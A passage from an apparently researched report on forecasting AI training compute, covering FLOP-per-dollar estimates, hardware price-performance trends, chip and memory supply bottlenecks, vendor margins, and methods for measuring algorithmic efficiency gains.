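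The server and network for each chip cost about as much as the chip itself. Cottier and colleagues' multipliers (1.64 and 1.23) bring the total hardware cost to about $52,400 per chip. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reports that the H100 performs up to 1.4e12 FLOP per second per watt, which implies about 700 watts for the chip alone. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 work out to a higher figure, about 1,260 watts per chip, presumably because they also cover the rest of the server and the cooling. Four years of electricity at 1,260 watts would cost about $3,500, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

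**5e22 FLOP ÷ $55,900 ≈ 9e17 FLOP per dollar**

That is about twice the 4e17 that Epoch AI used for 2023, and close to the 1e18 implied by the estimated compute and cost of Grok 4. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Change to the example | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 9e17 |
| Count only the price of the chip | 1.9e18 |
| 30% or 50% utilisation | 6.7e17 or 1.1e18 |
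| 10% utilisation | 2.2e17 |
| Three-year or six-year working life | 6.8e17 or 1.3e18 |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 1.8e18 |
| Rent at $2.12 an hour instead of buying | 6.7e17 |
| Nvidia's newer GB300 instead of the H100 | about 2e18 |

The last row assumes that servers, networks and power make up the same share of the cost, and that the training program can use the number formats in which the GB300 reaches its peak speed.

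A chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and a FLOP count treats them alike even though the shorter numbers are less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit peak speed, which understates how much computation a dollar buys in modern training. It also leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and infrastructure, which has the opposite effect.

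An owner in this example pays about $1.60 per chip-hour if the chip runs around the clock, compared with $2.12 for a renter. The renter's price includes the provider's profit, but the renter doesn't pay for chips that sit idle between jobs. Under Cottier and colleagues' method, a chip loses more value in its first year than in later years, so an owner who does a 90-day run on a brand-new cluster gets only about 7e17 FLOP per dollar.

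Utilisation has the widest plausible range. The 10% in the table is within Denain and Wu's range for reinforcement learning, and it cuts the result to a quarter. Making up that loss would take about four years of hardware improvement at 1.4× a year.

### How fast has it improved?

In 2017 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, found that the 32-bit FLOP per second a dollar could buy on the cheapest hardware was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Over the previous quarter-century, it had grown tenfold about every four years.

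Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found a faster rate in a 2022 study for Epoch AI. They fitted a trend to 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most developers train on) from two merged datasets, covering releases between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in their data that researchers had used for well-known AI models, and 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the best value in each month. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that the AI figure partly reflected laboratories paying for better GPUs over time, and they recommended assuming a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

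Number format made little difference to how fast performance per dollar grew. For 16-bit arithmetic, it doubled every 2.3 years. An earlier analysis by Bergal had found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic, but the 1.8-year figure was based on only nine data points.

Later work at Epoch AI covered only machine-learning chips. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats and from tensor cores, the circuits that chip designers add for AI arithmetic. To compare prices fairly, Epoch AI divided the inflation-adjusted price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. Most estimates from this period fall between 1.35× and 1.4× a year.

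Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a faster 49% a year since 2023. The underlying data end in late 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by the total that buyers paid:

**performance per dollar = sum of (peak performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

Each chip is weighted by the money spent on it. Peak performance is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide does not increase it. The 49% estimate, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, is in constant 2025 dollars. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%, which is the right one to use with a spending trend that also isn't adjusted.

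| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest hardware, 32-bit | to 2017 | 1.15–1.26× | 3–5 years |
| Best-value GPU each month | 2006–2021 | 1.26× | 2.95 years |
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.33× | 2.46 years |
| GPUs used in AI research | 2006–2021 | 1.40× | 2.07 years |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

### Why the recent gain came in steps

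A chip's speed is fixed by its design, and prices fell slowly while demand was strong. Price cuts and inflation together raised the H100's performance per dollar by only about 25% between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Most of the improvement came when buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The GB200 offers about 1.75 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the 2025 price, and the GB300 about 2.3 times.

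Average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100. Blackwell's share of spending then rose to 20% in the last quarter of 2024, 47% in the next quarter and 79% by the end of 2025. During that shift, average performance per dollar grew roughly 100% a year.

A trend fitted to three years of data with one such step in them is fragile. Epoch AI's average rose from 5.6e11 to 1.4e12 bit-operations per second per dollar between the first quarter and the last, or only about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because the data stay flat and then climb. However, Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, and a 37-fold gain over nine years is also about 49% a year. Two chips are weaker evidence than a trend through hundreds, but the comparison spans several generations.

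The average also differs slightly from the price a frontier developer pays. In early 2025 about a tenth of the money went to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under US export limits, which offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include its margin.

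### Cotra's forecast and its two starting points

Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Computation per dollar then grows 1.32× a year and takes 50 years to reach her cap of a millionfold improvement. She chose this rate as a compromise between the slower progress of 2008 to 2018, when computation per dollar doubled every three to four years, and the older, faster trend, which had lasted much longer and survived several changes of technology. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a large improvement on its predecessor, the V100.

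Her 2020 forecast starts at 1e17 FLOP per dollar that year, which implies about 4e17 in 2025. In 2022 she raised the starting point nearly tenfold and kept the rate of improvement, which gives the 3.8e18 for 2025 that Hadshar reports. She raised it because the A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and utilisation had risen from about a third to about half. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, these corrections multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or 9.4.

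The worked example falls between Cotra's two versions. An H100, at 9e17 FLOP per dollar, is about twice the 2020 version's figure for 2025, and a GB300, at 2e18, is about half the 2022 version's. Anyone rerunning her model needs to check which version a spreadsheet contains, because the two differ by eight years of improvement at her assumed rate.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected 7e17 FLOP per dollar in 2024, with a doubling every 4.1 years after that. Hadshar judged in 2023 that their starting figure was already too low and that Cotra's 2022 figure would prove closer. The tournament's question concerned the retail price of a processor, and an H100 bought at its 2025 price and run at full utilisation for four years yields 4.8e18 FLOP per dollar, which supports Hadshar's judgment. The superforecasters' figure looks much more accurate when compared with FLOP per dollar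 of a run's full cost, but that is not what the question asked them to forecast.

Cotra's growth rate has held up better than either starting point. Astral Codex Ten judged her forecast of the yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar to be close, and the recent trend is, if anything, faster. She called these forecasts the ones in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken" because she had not interviewed any hardware experts, and she trusted them only until about 2040.

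### What could end the trend

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that her 2.5-year halving time for the price of computation was too optimistic. It forecasts a halving every three to four years or slower, and gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones would be reached later than she projected. Its main evidence is that Median Group, a research group, had found that the price halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and that progress in supercomputers had also slowed. The comment attributes the slowdown mostly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so that each generation of chips could run faster without overheating. One reader replied, correctly so far, that AI developers could beat the general trend for perhaps a decade through specialised chips, better networks and shorter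 number formats.

Developers can make such gains only once, however. Cotra noted that moving data made up 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU. She estimated that chips with memory closer to the arithmetic could cut total costs about threefold, and that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could halve them again. Together these savings give a factor of six, equal to about six and a half years of progress on her trend. She expected the gains from specialisation within five to ten years of 2020, so some of the rapid improvement since 2023 may be this one-off gain. The scope for shortening numbers further is also limited, since four halvings take 16 bits down to one.

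Energy sets a more lasting limit. Electricity is only about 6% of the cost in the worked example, but even if the hardware were free, electricity would limit an H100 to about 1.4e19 FLOP per dollar, 16 times the full-cost figure. Price-performance growing 1.4× a year would reach that limit in about eight years. For that growth to continue, chips must use less energy per operation as well as cost less. Rahman finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved 40% a year.

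The same arithmetic can test Cotra's cap, a millionfold improvement on her revised 2020 figure, or about 1e24 FLOP per dollar. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys 4.5e7 joules, so each operation could use at most 4.5e-17 joules, about 70,000 times less than the H100 system in the example. Efficiency gains of 40% a year would take 33 years to reach that level. The cap is physically possible, but the margin is small. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9e-21 joules (Landauer's limit), so an operation at the cap could erase only about 15,000 bits. An ordinary 16-bit multiplier probably erases hundreds or thousands per operation, and real transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the limit. Cotra listed it with optical, quantum and three-dimensional circuits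 as technologies that might extend the trend.

The cost of chip factories may limit hardware progress sooner than physics does. In the discussion of the same critique, a commenter who works in the chip industry pointed out that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. Starting from a $17 billion factory that opened in 2020, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. That date is an upper bound, since the money would run out long before then. If hardware had improved only because companies spent more on factories, holding that spending to a fixed share of the economy would lengthen hardware's doubling time from 3.5 years to about 20. Another reader objected that each new factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

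Stacking transistors in layers can add more of them without the cost of finer circuits, but each layer has to go through the chipmaking machines again, which adds its own cost and another risk of ruining the chip. If each pass has a 1% chance of causing a fatal flaw, about 90% of chips still work after 10 passes and about 37% after 100.

### Is the long-run forecast just a bet on Moore's law?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast depended almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would continue, because developers can afford almost any amount of compute if chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades.

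Cotra's model gives a 78% chance that developers can afford a transformative model by 2100. With no improvement in hardware after 2020, the figure drops to 34%, so more than half of the probability depends on decades of better chips. With a roughly 900-fold improvement, it is 52%. The chance rises steadily as hardware improves because her estimate of the compute required spans about 20 orders of magnitude, and each tenfold fall in price brings more of that range within budget.

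Astral Codex Ten replies that continued progress in chips is one background assumption among many, and that AI as capable as people now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. Hardware does matter less when spending grows fast. If spending grew 3.5× a year for five years, it would rise 525-fold, while price-performance would rise 3-fold at the slowest rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured and 7-fold at the newest rate. Less than a year of spending growth would make up that difference. But over 50 years, price-performance would improve a millionfold if the price of computation halved every 2.5 years and 20,000-fold if it halved every 3.5 years, a 50-fold gap.

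This reply depends on the scale-up lasting until such AI arrives, which is itself a forecast. If spending levels off first, nostalgebraist's objection will apply to every year after that.

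## When do chip supply and vendor margins limit what money can buy?

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar assumes that a developer can buy any number of chips at the trend price. This assumption is reasonable for a small buyer, but the largest developers now use a sizeable part of the world's output. Suppose a developer budgets $10 billion for a four-month run. At the 9e17 FLOP per dollar worked out above for an H100, that would buy 9e27 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4.1e21 FLOP in four months, so the run needs about 2.2 million H100s. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for all of its work. If it had given 40% of them to such a run, it would have got 2.8e27 FLOP, less than a third of the budgeted amount.

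A projection therefore needs two estimates, and the lower one counts:

**compute for the run = the smaller of dollars × FLOP per dollar, and chips the developer can obtain and power × FLOP per chip over the run**

The world's supply of usable chips is the number that factories produce or the number that data centres can power, whichever is lower. One developer's supply depends on its share of the world's compute.

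### What extra money does when supply is fixed

Chipmakers decide how many chips to make well before anyone buys them. Suppose they can deliver 10 million H100-equivalents this year. If buyers have $250 billion to spend, a price of $25,000 per unit sells the whole output. If buyers have $500 billion, the price can rise to $50,000 for the same 10 million units, which halves FLOP per dollar.

Given more time, a higher price draws out more production. If output rises by ε per cent for every 1% rise in price, then

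**compute bought ∝ spending^(ε / (1 + ε))**

Doubling spending buys no extra compute if ε, the price elasticity of chip supply, is 0. It buys 1.4 times as much compute if ε is 1, and 1.7 times as much if ε is 4. The usual projection assumes that ε is extremely large.

Chip vendors don't always raise prices when they run short. Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the cost of making it. For the quarter to October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4%, slightly below the 74.6% of a year earlier, even though its chief executive said that cloud GPUs were sold out. Buyers waited or signed contracts further ahead. A developer with money but no contract could get fewer chips than its budget implied, even if list prices stayed the same.

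Scarcity shows up more clearly in rental prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they had risen about 30% that year, whereas the hourly rent for a given chip normally falls as better ones arrive. A renter who paid 30% more for the same type of chip got 23% fewer FLOP per dollar, while a forecast using the 1.4× trend would have predicted 40% more. That forecast is 1.8 times the actual figure. The error is smaller for developers with long contracts or access to newer chips. For developers that own their chips, the forecast is too low, because chips that rent for more also keep their resale value longer than Cottier and colleagues' amortisation method assumes.

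Anthropic's deal with xAI may be another example. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the money paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. If Anthropic got the same capacity at Colossus 2 as well, the price would be $2.85, still above the $2.12 midpoint assumed for GPT-4.5's chips. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium, but outsiders don't know how much of Colossus 2 the deal includes.

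Buyers also pay more for components. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* notes that Microsoft's outlook of $190 billion in capital spending for its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion, or 13%, for higher component prices, which buys no additional compute. Meta raised its range for 2026 capital spending by $10 billion and gave the same reason.

Prices could rise further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run finished models grows about 3.4× a year, while the amount of text users want to process grows about 10×. This matters for training because developers use many of the same chips to train models and to run them. The demand estimate is rough because it mixes requests to large and small models. In late 2025, the chips could probably still meet demand except for very long inputs.

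### Which part of the supply chain is short?

An AI chip needs a logic die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer that does the arithmetic. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the die quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two, and nearly all leading AI chips use the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's version, called CoWoS.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much of each input went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest US designers of AI chips. The quantities come mainly from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components.

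| Input | Main suppliers | Quantity | Four designers' share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers (3–5 nm) | TSMC, about 90% | about 3.8 million in 2025 | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 90,000–110,000 expected at the end of 2026 | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 | over 90% |

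Logic wafers were the easiest input to get, because phones, computers and networking equipment use most of them, and AI chip designers can outbid those buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the logic in Nvidia's B200 costs $900 and a wafer costs about $17,000, so by a rough calculation one wafer yields about 19 chips. Five million such chips would take about 265,000 wafers, or 7% of the 2025 total.

Packaging has no such reserve, since AI already uses most of the capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) describes the bottleneck as loosening in the first half of 2026, but TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced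 Capacity* describes a chronic shortage, with orders spilling over to other packaging firms and to Intel. Both could be right if the spillover eased the load on TSMC's own lines.

Memory became the bottleneck in 2025, and in late 2026 it is the constraint with the strongest evidence. The four designers used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines that print the circuits. Nvidia's November results fit this account. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because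 of multiyear memory agreements.

Newer chips make the shortage worse because they carry more memory. At about $15 per gigabyte, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 would supply enough memory for about 12 million B200s (192 gigabytes each) or 8 million B300s (288 gigabytes each). Ordinary memory has become expensive too. In a blog post, Alderson shows the price of one common type rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects relief when new factories open in large numbers in 2028.

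If the memory shortage eases, advanced wafers may become the next constraint. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which began selling in quantity in the autumn of 2026, use TSMC's 3 nm process, so AI will take a larger share of the most advanced wafers. Epoch AI expects these wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, and TrendForce was already describing a worsening 3 nm shortage in April.

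Chips also need electricity to run. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of those 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. If the total computing power of the chips added each year grows 2.5× annually and their energy efficiency improves 1.4×, the power needed to run them grows about 1.8× a year.

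Power shortages can delay particular sites, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, but the evidence that power limits total compute worldwide is weaker than the evidence that memory does. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware after delivery, and by late that year this had fallen to weeks. If finished chips were piling up for lack of power, installation times should have lengthened. Other companies may still face delays, and Alderson suspects that most large projects are slipping because they lack power, memory or construction workers.

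### How fast is supply growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6×, as sales of Nvidia's new H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT. With performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, growth of 2.5× implies that real spending on chips rises about 1.7× a year. The cost of the largest training runs is growing faster, at 3.5× a year, which is possible only while those runs take a rising share of total chip spending.

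Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips. Later figures suggest a lull. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026 but sold nearly $20 billion worth in the following quarter. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Google's TPUs shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

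Dean forecast AI chip production from the supply chain in April 2025, for the *AI 2027* scenario. He multiplies the total area of AI chips produced, counted in units the size of an H100, by the average performance per unit of area. For 2025 that is 9 million units × 1.22, or 11 million H100-equivalents. He projects that area will grow 1.65× a year and performance per area 1.35×, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, so production in H100-equivalents would grow about 2.25× a year.

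The 1.65× annual growth in area comes from packaging and memory. Dean expects makers to expand each at about 2× a year, but divides this by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, with more layers of memory in each stack and more failures in packaging. He considers wafers very unlikely to limit production before the end of 2027. After that, he expects them to cut the growth in area to about 1.25× a year. With the same gains in performance, compute production would then grow about 1.7× a year.

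Actual sales have run somewhat ahead of him.

| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New chips, 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
| Growth in new chips, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2× | 2.7× |
| Total by the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Total by the end of 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million if new sales grow 2.5× |

The difference for 2025 is small given the uncertainty in the counts. The figure for 2026 is an extrapolation, but Epoch AI's estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6× over the past year points to a similar total.

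Dean's packaging assumption held for about a year. Estimated as the average of capacity at the start and end of each year, TSMC's packaging output roughly doubled in 2025, as he assumed before adjusting for difficulty. Under reported plans, it will grow only about 1.6× in 2026. If compute still grows 2.5×, either each packaged wafer is providing much more performance or other firms are doing more of the packaging.

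Dean also underestimated the cost, projecting $600 billion of AI data-centre spending in 2026, whereas Epoch AI expects it to approach an annualised $1 trillion. Spending may therefore be up to two-thirds above his forecast, while compute is about a quarter above his compute forecast. Rising prices would produce this gap, although some of the money pays for buildings that will open later, and an annualised rate can exceed the year's actual total.

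### How much of the price is markup?

A chip's price follows from its production cost and the seller's gross margin:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

At a 75% margin, a chip that costs $1 to make sells for $4. If the margin falls to 50%, it sells for $2, so compute per dollar doubles.

| Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost | Compute per dollar, relative to a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
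| 85% | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 3 |
| 0% | 1 | 4 |

This doubling is a one-time gain equal to about 1.7 years of hardware progress at the recent rate, and afterwards compute per dollar grows no faster than before. A vendor that gave up its entire 75% margin could increase compute per dollar at most fourfold.

Nvidia's margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, almost the same as two years earlier. Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings* reports that the company expects 71–72% in the next quarter, as it increases production of its new systems. If production costs stayed the same, that fall would imply prices about 12% lower. But margins can also fall because costs rise, which doesn't help buyers, and the high initial cost of producing the new systems is a likelier explanation here than a price cut.

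Nvidia's margin on the chip alone is higher than its company-wide average. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that memory costs about $2,900, packaging $1,100, losses from failed packaging $1,000 and the logic dies $900, with the rest going to parts such as power delivery and the circuit board. At reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000, Nvidia keeps about 80% of the price. For the earlier H100, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the margin above 85%.

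Epoch AI's estimate covers only the manufacture of the chip module, not research, software, servers or networks. Nvidia probably earns less on the complete systems that bring in most of its Blackwell revenue. The packaging losses are also very uncertain, ranging from $420 to $1,700 per chip.

Because the chip is only part of a cluster's cost, a lower chip price raises a run's FLOP per dollar by less than the table suggests. In the H100 example, the chip accounts for $26,000 of the $55,900 total. Halving its price cuts the total to $42,900, which raises FLOP per dollar by about 30%. FLOP per dollar would come close to doubling only if the sellers of servers and network equipment cut their prices too.

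Margins also multiply increases in production cost. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $9,300 to make. To keep an 80% margin, Nvidia would have to raise the price from $32,000 to $46,500, adding $14,500 to cover $2,900 of extra memory cost. If it kept the price at $32,000, its margin would fall to about 71%. This is a realistic concern, since Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

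When supply is the limit, lower vendor margins do not create more compute. If Nvidia halved its prices, memory supply would still limit the number of chips. The savings would go to the buyers who got the chips, or to memory makers if they raised their prices. A forecaster who expects a shortage through 2027 should therefore hesitate to count on a large gain from falling margins over the same years.

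### What developers gain from custom chips

Google and Amazon avoid most of Nvidia's markup by designing their own chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's data on chip sales give a price or cost for each type, along with its computing power:

| Chip | Price or cost | H100-equivalents per chip | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.3 | $9,500 |
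| Google TPU v5p | $6,400 | 0.46 | $13,800 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,300 | 0.93 | $4,600 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

On these figures, Trainium2 provides about four times as much peak speed per dollar as an H100. As with Google's TPUs, this compares the owner's cost with Nvidia's selling price and excludes the owner's design costs. Peak speed is also a poor guide to how easily a training program can use the chip.

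The gain is smaller when measured by spending on whole servers. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google spent $22,000 on AI servers for each H100-equivalent it added, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000, about 1.7× as much. Amazon did not have a similar advantage because its own chips were at an earlier stage. Dean expected Google's advantage to almost disappear in 2025 as the others moved to Nvidia's newer chips.

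A developer that rents custom chips gets only part of the saving. Anthropic uses TPUs and Trainium but pays Google's and Amazon's cloud prices, which include their profit. It saves the most when these companies compete for its business or accept lower margins because they own a stake in it.

Custom chips increase the compute their owners can buy by more than they increase the world's total compute. TPUs and Trainium need the same HBM and CoWoS packaging as Nvidia's chips, so while those are in short supply, each extra TPU uses memory and packaging that could have gone to another chip. The total then rises only if the custom chip gets more computation out of each gigabyte of memory or each packaged wafer than the chip it displaces.

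## How is algorithmic progress measured?

Money, chip prices and chip supply determine how many FLOP a training run can use. Effective compute also depends on how much each FLOP achieves, and no price list records that, so researchers have to infer it from finished models. They choose a level of performance, such as a score on a standard test, find how much compute the best method of each year needs to reach it, and fit a trend to the decline. If the compute needed falls from C₀ to C₁ in t years, then

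**yearly factor = (C₀ / C₁)^(1/t)**

If the best method of 2020 needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a given score and the best method of 2023 needs 1e23, the compute required has fallen 10-fold in three years, or about 2.2× a year. Many studies report a halving time instead. A halving time of eight months equals about 2.8× a year.

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because a new model usually has both a better method and a bigger training budget than the old one. Researchers can separate the two effects by retraining old and new designs under the same conditions, or by fitting a statistical model to many published results.

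### Retraining models to match AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained about 15 neural network designs, using public code and mostly standard settings. They counted the FLOP each design used to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's top five predictions included the right label for 79.1% of the test images.

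Six designs, including AlexNet, held the record for the least compute at some point between 2012 and 2019. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet 44 times less. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the arithmetic per pass. A 44-fold fall over seven years means compute halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

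Small choices changed the result substantially. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and comparing against that shorter run would have given 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how much each training step changes the parameters, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of two to four. The 44× covers only EfficientNet's final training run, not the automated search that produced its design.

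Algorithmic efficiency improved faster on other tasks. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold over three years, halving every six months. The compute needed fell 8-fold in about a year for the board game Go and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota, but Hernandez and Brown treat those two results separately because each came mostly from a single research group.

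"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also multiplies the 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest runs, and gets a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute in six years. It describes this step as more speculative than the rest of the paper.

### Fitting a curve to published models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the answer depends heavily on the chosen target. They built on a dataset of 124 published ImageNet models and fitted accuracy as a function of effective compute and effective data, both of which can improve with time. For compute, the fitted relationship is

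**log of effective compute = a + b × year + c × log(compute)**

Here b measures how much a year of better methods adds, and c measures how much extra compute adds. Their ratio converts a year of better methods into an equivalent increase in compute, so the halving time is ln 2 × c/b years. With b estimated at 0.159 and c at 0.154, that is about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to random samples of the data and got a mean of nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. This corresponds to a gain of 2.5× per year, with a range of 1.4× to 10×.

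In their model, the rate of progress also depends on the accuracy target. The compute needed for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level when only one guess is allowed, halves every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, near the best results of the time, it halves every 20 days. Taken literally, 20 days would mean a gain of more than 200,000× a year. Early methods would have needed enormous compute to reach 88%, if they could reach it at all, so almost any later method looks like a huge improvement.

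Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. That can't be the whole explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu's own model gives 7.7 months for a slightly easier target, about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. They also point to better software libraries, which benefit retrained old models too. This is less convincing because both studies count operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. The interval of 3.6 to 25 months includes 16, so the two results may not conflict.

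Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to text. They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and could use 231 of them. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

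**error ≈ A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β**

Effective parameters and effective data each grow at a steady yearly rate as methods improve. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add. If both doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), close to the 3× that Epoch AI used to calculate the best length for a training run. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Versions in which the exponents α and β change over time did almost as well as the one they chose, so the data cannot show whether progress took the form the formula assumes.

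The part of the gain that came from a better balance between model size and training data, which researchers found in 2022, is easier to check. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change alone cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. Growth in compute still contributed more than algorithms to the overall improvement in language models from 2012 to 2023.

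### One scale for many benchmarks

Predicting the next word is a poor test of what recent models are for, and most other tests last only a year or two before the best models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score rises from 0% to 100% along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then relate capability to training compute:

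**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k compares models of different sizes that share one training recipe, so that it excludes gains from better algorithms. Three model families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

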